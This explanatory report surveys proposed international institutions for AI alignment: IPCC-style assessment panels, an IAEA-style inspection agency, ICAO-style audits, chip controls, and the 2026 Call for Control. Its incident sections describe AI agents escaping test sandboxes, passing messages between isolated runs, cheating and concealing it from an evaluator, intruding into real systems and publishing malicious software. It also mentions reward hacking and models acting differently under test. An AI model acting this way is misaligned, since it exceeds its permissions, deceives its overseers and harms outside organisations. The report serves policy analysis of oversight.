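# International institutions for AI alignment: proposed models and the obstacles to building them in time

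## Background: AI alignment, international institutions and the shortage of time

International institutions for AI alignment are bodies, most of them still only proposed, through which states would jointly keep advanced artificial intelligence safe and under human control. Their designers usually model them on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities; or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Dozens of designs have appeared since 2023. As of early December 2026, no international body has the power to inspect an AI developer or to halt its work.

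### Alignment, frontier models and loss of control

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and to stay under human control. This is difficult because developers train a model instead of writing rules for its behavior. They adjust billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on examples and practice tasks, but the score only approximates what they want. For example, a model rewarded whenever its program passes a test can learn to fool the test instead of writing a working program. Researchers call this reward hacking.

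Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Many of these models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with software tools and often internet access. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, set out three conditions for it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it added that uncertainty about whether one will happen is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

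A government can require safety tests of every model that companies build on its territory. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) explained in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may still fail within the state that adopts it, because people there can use foreign models over the internet, and an accident or attack involving a foreign model can do damage there. A government that tightens its rules also has to worry that its companies will fall behind foreign rivals, an argument that opponents of AI regulation were already using in 2023.

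This reasoning shows that most states depend on rules made in the few countries where frontier developers are based. An agreement among those countries might protect the rest if it held, so the reasoning does not show that every state must join a single body.

### The incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the argument about foreign models rested largely on forecasts. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The UN panel reconstructed the events in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, using disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests acted without a human directing the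 individual steps. They got past network restrictions and passed messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

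Anthropic at first judged these events closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It withdrew that judgment in September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Researchers re-ran the model from midway points in the record, with stronger signs that its surroundings were real. It mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and that it had been reckless in pursuit of its task. In a simulated replica of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The company found no coordination between models, no concealment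 and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Governments reported two further cases. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. On September 23 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia's own laws on AI development could not have prevented this, because an American company had developed the agent.

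Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the emphasis on alignment. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argued that the panel had turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery and pushed ordinary liability law aside. They have a point, since Anthropic itself believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, and the panel acknowledged that OpenAI had overlooked basic security practices. But an open connection explains only how Mythos 5 got out, not why it kept attacking despite increasing signs that the target was real. The dispute matters for institutional design because an agency that treats such events as negligence would inspect companies' security and assign liability, whereas one that treats them as misalignment would also have to test the models.

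### How states build an institution

An international institution is normally based on a treaty, sometimes called a statute, charter or convention, which sets out the body's purpose, who may join and what members owe. A governing body makes the decisions. Large organizations often have both an assembly of all members, which meets about once a year, and a smaller board that runs affairs between meetings. The IAEA, for instance, has a General Conference of all its members and a Board of Governors of 35. A secretariat of permanent staff does the daily work, and members fund it through fixed shares of a budget, often supplemented by voluntary contributions. Some institutions may only study and advise. Others can write standards, send inspectors or rule on violations, but governments are far less willing to grant these powers.

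States make a treaty in a fixed sequence of steps. They first agree on a mandate, often a UN General Assembly resolution, that sets out what they will negotiate and in what forum. Delegations then negotiate draft texts, often by consensus, which means that a text passes only if no state formally objects. Once they agree on the wording, they adopt the text and governments sign it. By signing, a state usually expresses support without being bound. It consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, and many constitutions require a vote in the legislature first. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. The treaty enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it (fifty for the 1992 UN climate convention), and it binds only the states that have joined.

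Negotiators who cannot settle everything at once may choose a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions but leaves binding detail to later treaties called protocols. Each protocol must also be ratified.

States can avoid most of this if they give the institution little power. The General Assembly created the UN scientific panel by resolution on August 26, 2025, without ratification. The panel's secretariat draws on existing UN staff, and the UN has no right to approve or alter its findings. But the panel may only inform governments, not tell them what to do, and companies don't have to give it access.

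### From one analogy to seven models

The best-known proposal came from three founders of OpenAI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than any existing system. The agency would cover every project above a certain level of capability or compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Individual countries would still decide questions such as what an AI may say. In June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he favored an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, while noting that only member states could create one. He repeated his support before the Security Council in July.

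Academic surveys followed within weeks and put less weight on the nuclear comparison. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, Ho (2023) called analogies a useful start but warned that AI would be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. In a fuller study, Ho and colleagues therefore started from eight functions that institutions could perform. Four concern science and technology, namely safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules, namely setting standards, helping states carry them out, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They grouped these functions into four possible institutions and listed no existing international effort to monitor compliance.

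By late 2023, the literature contained at least 47 proposals for new AI institutions, which can be grouped by function into seven models. The table shows where the four institutions described by Ho and colleagues, marked with an asterisk, fit among these models.

| Function | Existing example | AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI* |
| Build political consensus and norms | UN climate conferences, OECD | International AI Organization |
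| Coordinate policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization* |
| Enforce standards or restrictions | IAEA safeguards department | Registry of advanced AI chips; International AI Safety Agency |
| Stabilize and respond to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board |
| Conduct joint research | CERN | AI Safety Project*; "CERN for AI" |
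| Distribute benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative* |

The rows overlap. The Advanced AI Governance Organization might also monitor compliance, which would move it toward enforcement. The IAEA can serve as an example for four of the seven functions because it coordinates regulation, inspects, helps in emergencies and keeps a reserve of nuclear fuel for members. A politician who calls for "an IAEA for AI" has therefore not said which of these functions the agency would perform.

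Ho and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their proposals. A commission would have little research to assess and would have to resist politicization. A governance organization would struggle to keep its standards current and to persuade states to join. Wide distribution of AI could spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones, and a joint safety project might draw researchers away from the companies whose models most need safety work.

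Government interest has since grown. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's high-level debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, although the US government opposes anything that amounts to global governance.

### Why speed matters

METR publishes the most widely used measure of how fast AI is advancing, the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first establish how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the time people need. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model's chance of success is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the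 work rather than how long a model can run unattended, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In March 2025 the time horizon of the best public models was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at several working days in November 2026, using a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold a year. METR (2026) had earlier estimated a doubling time of around seven months between 2019 and 2025, or slightly more than a threefold increase a year.

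The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026) raises a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and he found the gap widening. The trend is therefore a poor guide to when AI will do a whole job, but a better one to its progress on well-specified technical tasks, such as the cybersecurity exercises in which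 the incidents of 2026 arose.

For anyone designing an institution, fast progress causes several separate problems. Safeguards age: the UN panel doubts that those designed today will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. The number of parties to control also grows. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a capability that only a few companies can afford now may later be within reach of many actors. And progress may feed on itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR study of Anthropic which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own part in the research. (RSI stands for recursive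 self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

In July 2026, Guterres warned that governments and the public will lose influence over where AI leads if it keeps advancing before they agree on common rules (UN News, 2026). But rules that states write early may fit the wrong risks. If negotiators put a technical limit into a treaty that enters into force two years later, and METR's trend holds, the limit will apply to models whose time horizon is about a hundred times longer than that of the models that existed when they chose it.

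## Scientific assessment on the model of the climate panel

The least demanding kind of AI institution establishes what scientists know, without writing rules, so that governments can argue from the same facts. The IPCC has done this for climate change since 1988, and the Deccan Chronicle reported in February 2026 that the UN's AI panel aims to do the same for AI. Governments have no say over the AI panel's text, which is largely why it works much faster than the IPCC, and also why no government has committed itself to the panel's findings.

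### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its 195 member governments commission reports in which volunteer scientists assess what others have published. The procedures that the IPCC (2011) revised at a session in Kampala set a fixed order of work:

1. Experts hold a scoping meeting and draft an outline of the report, which governments then approve.
2. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors. The IPCC's bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses among them.
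3. The authors write a first draft from the published literature and send it to outside experts for comment.
4. They revise the draft and send it to experts and governments.
5. They prepare the final chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Governments comment on the summary in writing and then meet to approve it.

Under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, the expert review normally lasts eight weeks, and organizers try not to schedule government reviews during the UN climate conferences. By the IPCC's count, its 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change had 176 lead authors, cited more than 8,000 publications, and received over 40,000 comments from 1,181 expert reviewers and 41 governments.

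At the approval session, delegates go through the summary line by line until they agree on every word. They have five days, plus a reserve day that they often use, according to ECO Magazine's *Top Climate Scientist*, an account by one of the lead authors. Scientists also attend and can suggest another wording when a government finds a sentence unclear, as long as it is consistent with the underlying report. The chapters go through a lighter procedure called acceptance. Governments accept them as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view without discussing each line (IPCC, 2024). Apart from minor corrections, authors may then change the chapters only to match the approved summary.

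The IPCC's first five assessments came out in 1990, 1996, 2001, 2007 and 2013. The fifth took six years and drew more than 140,000 review comments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*. The sixth cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. But the IPCC produced the first within two years of its founding, so a new scientific panel can start quickly even if it later slows down.

### What government approval buys and costs

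A delegation that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it in a later negotiation. This matters because the summary circulates far more widely than the chapters. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of the final stage of an IPCC report, describes how the report's sentences and figures appear in ministers' speeches and press coverage and later shape climate negotiations.

Governments know this, so they bargain over the wording. Since everyone has to agree, a single delegation can hold up a sentence until the others weaken or drop it. In 2014, for example, governments removed figures from a summary because the figures grouped emissions by countries' income, although the underlying report kept them. The final summary is usually more cautious than the science behind it, without contradicting it.

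For AI, the delay would probably be a bigger problem than the caution. By METR's November 2026 estimate, time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by about 40% during one eight-week expert review and double twenty times during a six-year cycle. The trend may not last that long, but an assessment on the IPCC's schedule would still describe systems that people had long since stopped using.

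### Two assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report is the older of the climate panel's two AI counterparts. Governments commissioned it in November 2023 at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it, and more than a hundred experts contribute. About thirty governments, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in.

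An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, so the work took a year even without an approval session. During that year the team published two short updates, on capabilities in October and on safeguards in November. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that when Bengio was asked in New Delhi in February 2026 what had changed since the first edition, he pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous agents.

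The UN panel has a broader task and a more formal basis. In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described its mandate as synthesizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without prescribing policy. It reports each year to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and can issue thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. The General Assembly limited its work to non-military matters, so it does not assess autonomous weapons or the misuse of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain.

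The vote on the panel's members divided the United States from China, Russia and its own European allies, which all voted in favor. *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the panel an overreach and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate." Two members are nevertheless from the United States, as many as from China. Several UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the forty seats, Euronews reported. The members' terms run until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information center in Washington.

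The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on July 1, after one three-day meeting in person and more than sixty online. The report represents a "broad consensus", which means that no member has to endorse every point. It covers much more than safety, including jobs, health care, child protection and the languages that AI models serve badly. The panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. A comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the UN (2026).

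The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had named the environment and child safety among the likely subjects of its briefs. Three weeks after the preliminary report, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the panel made that incident the subject of its first brief, released on September 21. In it, the panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, since an agent's local failure could spread across borders. The panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but made no recommendations. It published the brief as an "advance unedited version" that it can replace as evidence comes in.

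### Speed against scrutiny

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Every five to eight years | About once a year | Once a year, the first comprehensive one in 2027 |
| Shorter publications | Special reports | Updates between editions | Thematic briefs |
| Role of governments | Set the scope, nominate authors, approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
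| Who settles the wording | Governments and authors together | Chair and writers | The forty members |
| Right to unpublished company data | None, but little need for it | None | None |

The UN panel responded to a major incident within two months. A body that needs 195 governments to agree on each line could not have responded that fast. But the panel's figures still go out of date quickly. In July it reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, and by November METR's estimate of the doubling time was under four months.

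AI tools might speed up assessment. The panel cited evidence that they reduce the work of screening literature by roughly 60% in some research settings. SWP, a German policy research institute, published a paper in 2025 on what generative AI could mean for the IPCC, with scenarios ranging from the rise of AI agents to a public backlash. But faster reading would shorten only the drafting, because reviewers would still need weeks and delegates would still have to agree.

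The panel worked faster partly because it postponed outside review. It described the preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, whereas the IPCC consults them twice before publishing. Critics soon objected to things that outside reviewers might have questioned. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. He attributed this to an attempt at neutrality, which suggests that forty scientists seeking consensus can produce evasive wording even when no diplomats are involved.

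The brief drew the opposite complaint, that its language was too vivid. Tucker and colleagues cited a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward to benefit the group. The panel had explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behavior. That explanation covers most of the brief's vocabulary, but "willingly" describes a motive, and an outside reviewer would probably have asked for evidence of one.

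Governments do not control the panel's conclusions. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. Their independence from the AI industry is harder to secure because much of the expertise is there. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed. Such ties do not show that anyone altered a finding, but they give a government that dislikes the findings an easy reason to dismiss them. Because governments do not approve the panel's text, that government would not be contradicting anything it had endorsed.

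### When the evidence belongs to companies

Climate scientists work mostly at universities and public institutes, and an IPCC reviewer can look up nearly everything a draft report cites. AI developers, by contrast, produce much of the important evidence about their own products. The UN panel reported that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. The companies also design most of the safety tests for their models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. A panel whose mandate is to synthesize existing research therefore works from evidence that developers have partly selected.

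Outsiders can test a model once it is on the market, but the results are hard to interpret. The model may have memorized the answers to a public test during training. It may also recognize a test and behave differently than in normal use. One possible remedy is to train a second program to read the model's internal activity and predict, for example, whether it is being honest. For closed models, researchers can do this only if the company gives them deeper access than ordinary users have.

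The brief on agents shows how much the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI depends on voluntary disclosure. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept quiet, the panel would have had no incident to assess. Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions only by searching its own records. The panel warned that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but the panel has no power to require reports from anyone.

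This worsens what the panel calls the evidence dilemma, in which governments can either act now on weak evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. The panel took the idea from the International AI Safety Report, which it cites repeatedly and whose chair, Bengio, is also one of the panel's two co-chairs. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker confirmation than if separate groups had reached the same conclusions from separate data.

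### From agreed science to agreed policy

When Guterres launched the preliminary report, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to UN News. The IPCC's record suggests that knowing about a problem does not ensure that governments act on it. Its first assessment helped bring about the UN climate convention two years later. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming line by line, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from formally welcoming the report. The IPCC estimates that greenhouse gas emissions were 54% higher in 2019 than in 1990.

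Agreement on the facts removes doubt about the problem as an excuse for inaction, but governments can still disagree about who should bear the burden of solving it. A government could accept everything in the panel's brief and still refuse to restrain its developers while a rival's developers carried on.

Scientists also agree on less about AI than about climate. The IPCC attaches defined probabilities to many findings, so that "very likely" means at least 90%. The UN panel's brief gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, although much of the case for strict international rules depends on how likely that is. Governments can cite the brief to support either halting frontier development or leaving it alone.

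*UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (New Vision, 2026) reported that several panel members addressed this uncertainty in New York on the day they released the brief. They were responding to people outside the panel, including Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had said that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" before 2030. Barral replied that investing in fear was not that helpful. Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, criticized a debate in which AI risk is either existential or hardly matters. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

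The three did not contradict one another, and their dispute with Coxon was partly about tone. The panel's own press release that day also used alarming language, describing the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". The disagreement about extrapolation is deeper. Better drafting will not resolve it, because scientists would need more evidence of how frontier models behave in training and testing, and most of that evidence is in company records to which neither assessment has a right of access.

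## A standards and inspection agency on the model of the nuclear agency

A treaty could give an inspection agency the access to company records that the scientific assessments lack, which is the main reason people keep proposing an IAEA for AI. The real IAEA is weaker than people might assume from this comparison. It checks only what states have agreed to let it check, it cannot punish anyone, and it gained its present powers over forty years, mostly after states had evaded its earlier controls.

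### How the IAEA checks a state

The IAEA has authority over a country with a reactor only if the country has accepted nuclear safeguards. These are the declarations, measurements and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Most states have accepted them in an agreement that covers all the nuclear material they hold.

The state then declares its uranium, plutonium and thorium, hands over design information for the facilities that handle them, and reports every later change. Inspectors visit the facilities to compare the reports with what is there. A government may reject an individual inspector, but repeated refusals go to the Board of Governors.

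Inspectors report to the agency's director general, who takes serious cases to the Board, where member governments rather than the inspectors rule on violations. The Board can tell the state to correct the violation and can withdraw the agency's assistance. Under Article XII of the agency's statute, it must report non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Security Council decides on sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

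Governments decide whether a state has broken the rules, so diplomacy affects the timing. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site in August 2002. Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate a settlement, and the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. It reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006. If an AI agency took three and a half years over a case, the developer would have replaced the model several times before the agency ruled on it.

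### What each failure added

When the IAEA began work in 1957, it could inspect only nuclear material and equipment that it had supplied or that states had asked it to inspect. Its first safeguards rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors. A state could therefore put one reactor under inspection and build an uninspected one next to it. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and many governments expected more countries to follow.

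The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, closed that gap for the states that joined. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 kept their arsenals, and the treaty does not oblige them to admit inspectors.

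The new agreements legally covered all nuclear material, but in practice inspectors inspected what the state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors working under a Security Council mandate found that Iraq had taken advantage of this to run a large secret enrichment program, partly at Tuwaitha, where the IAEA had been inspecting other buildings for years. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared places. The agency demanded one in North Korea in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

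The Board responded in May 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it declares much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit undeclared locations, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but North Korea never has, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

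An AI agency that inspected only declared models and data centers would have the same weakness that Iraq exploited in nuclear inspections. It would also miss problems that developers don't know about, since Anthropic could not have declared intrusions it had not yet discovered.

### The aviation variant

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts standards for aircraft, crews and airports under a convention that states signed in Chicago in 1944. It does not inspect airlines itself. Its 193 member states write these standards into national law, license their own airlines and pilots, and notify ICAO where their rules differ.

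For decades nobody checked whether countries met ICAO's standards. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. In 1992 the US aviation regulator began assessing whether foreign authorities met the standards, and ICAO made its own audits compulsory in 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, a regulator with enough qualified staff, and a working system of licensing and surveillance.

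ICAO publishes the serious deficiencies it finds but cannot ground airlines, so the pressure to fix them comes from other countries. In June 2015, for example, ICAO flagged Thailand over the way its regulator certified airlines. The American regulator downgraded Thailand that December, which barred Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the flag in October 2017.

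*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed the same division of labor for AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards, audit whether each state enforced them, and certify jurisdictions, while national regulators would oversee companies. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop exporting specialized chips to that country.

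Governments normally have to be persuaded to give up trade to punish another state. Trager and colleagues suggested making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that ignored the restrictions would lose its own certificate. They also proposed agreeing on the organization's structure within six months of a summit and leaving the detailed standards for later.

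National regulators would deal with the companies, so no foreign official would need to see a model or its code. Trager and colleagues expected this to reassure states with frontier developers. But it also means the organization could check a company only through its regulator. If the United States had held a certificate in the summer of 2026, auditors would have asked whether an American regulator was supervising OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, but they would not have examined the tests themselves.

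The import ban's effectiveness also depends on which countries stay out. Banning products from a small uncertified country would cost members little. If the United States declined to seek certification, members would have to block anything made with American AI, including a great deal of software and many of their own companies' products. Governments would probably make exceptions, and the ban would no longer be an effective threat.

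### An agency backed by control of chips

The most detailed adaptation of the nuclear system is in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It proposes an International AI Agency, which would set standards and monitor compliance, and a Secure Chips Agreement, which would serve the same function as the NPT. Parties to the agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant.

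Companies would make most of the declarations to their own governments. Before training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a developer would notify its government and later submit a risk assessment. The developer would also describe its protection against theft and share safety test results. Owners of large data centers would report them, along with large computing jobs for foreign customers. The agency would harmonize these national rules and check that states applied them, at first by comparing companies' published policies with the findings of independent testers. It would then add remote monitoring of chips and, last, visits to data centers.

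The chips would need their own registry, in which producers and sellers record each transfer. Belfield thought reports from six companies would be enough to start one: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

Only a few states would have to take part at first, because the key steps of chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Other countries would join to get chips, and they would have to keep complying to get newer ones, since each generation is soon out of date. Belfield's proposed agency would also help them with skills and computing infrastructure because, like the IAEA's, its task would be both to spread a technology and to keep it safe.

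China would probably not be a member. Belfield saw the advantage of having every frontier developer under the same rules, but he expected rivalry, Chinese anger at American export controls and Western fears of espionage to keep China out. An agency without China would still protect members from one another, but it would not ease the fear of falling behind foreign rivals, which in the United States is mostly a fear of China.

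Two of the proposal's foundations have weakened since 2024. The first was the American reporting rule for large training runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 along with the executive order that contained it. The second is Belfield's assumption that the most capable models will keep needing the most compute. He acknowledged that major algorithmic improvements would make his scenarios much less compelling. If the compute needed to reach a given performance falls tenfold every two years, as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cited, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 needs about 10^25 today and would fall below a 10^26 threshold. Belfield wanted the threshold to rise over time so that it would cover only a few frontier systems. That would limit the burden on industry, but it would also exempt models that regulators would have considered dangerous two years earlier.

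### What the Call for Control asks for

The idea of an agency reached national leaders in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal on September 21. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes three requests and refers to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems.

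Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

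The last request is cautiously worded, since it is only to explore creating an institution. That institution could "enable" verification by publishing test methods or accrediting evaluators, without sending inspectors. When a model crosses a threshold, the institution would call a meeting. The signatories did not ask for it to have the power to stop the model, or anything like the Board's power to judge a state and refer it to the Security Council.

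Headlines made the Call sound firmer than its text. The Hindustan Times headline *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) omits the word "explore", while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, refers more accurately to a "possible" oversight body. The Call is not legally binding, even on the leaders who signed it.

The thresholds do not exist yet either. In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed that some AI capabilities could pose severe risks, such as meaningfully helping non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the United States among the signatories. They hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris, but the declaration from that summit in February 2025 contained none.

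Twenty-two leaders, representing twenty countries and the European Commission, signed the Call at its launch. A twenty-first country had joined by the next day. By November 2 the number was about thirty, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). The original signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain, France or India. Of the five places that Belfield's chip agreement would need, only the Netherlands signed at the launch. The Call therefore began with broad support from countries that use frontier AI, but very little from those that could block others from getting the means to build it.

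### The network of testing institutes

The closest existing mechanism to an inspectorate is a network of government institutes that test AI models. Britain set up the first institute in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British government announced an agreement to link such institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members taking part: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare methods. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

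Belfield expected his agency to grow out of this network. If the institutes agreed on the best way to test for a particular danger, and each government wrote that procedure into its own rules, this would create an international standard without a treaty. Developers would have a reason to cooperate, since they would rather go through one set of tests than ten.

The institutes have some of the expertise an agency would need. Britain's AI Security Institute observed Mythos 5's unauthorized actions in its own tests, so at least one government can discover such behavior for itself. But the network has no treaty and does not include China. Its members do not have to make declarations to one another, it cannot demand access to a model in any country, and it has no board that could find a state or a company in violation.

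Recent agreements between members and other countries are no stronger. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which ministers signed in Oslo on November 12, commits the two countries to explore sharing testing and evaluation practices. It creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. Norway had launched the Call seven weeks earlier, but settled for this even with a close partner.

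More staff and better tests would improve the network's technical work, but it would become an agency only if governments accepted duties toward it, as states do when they sign a safeguards agreement.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

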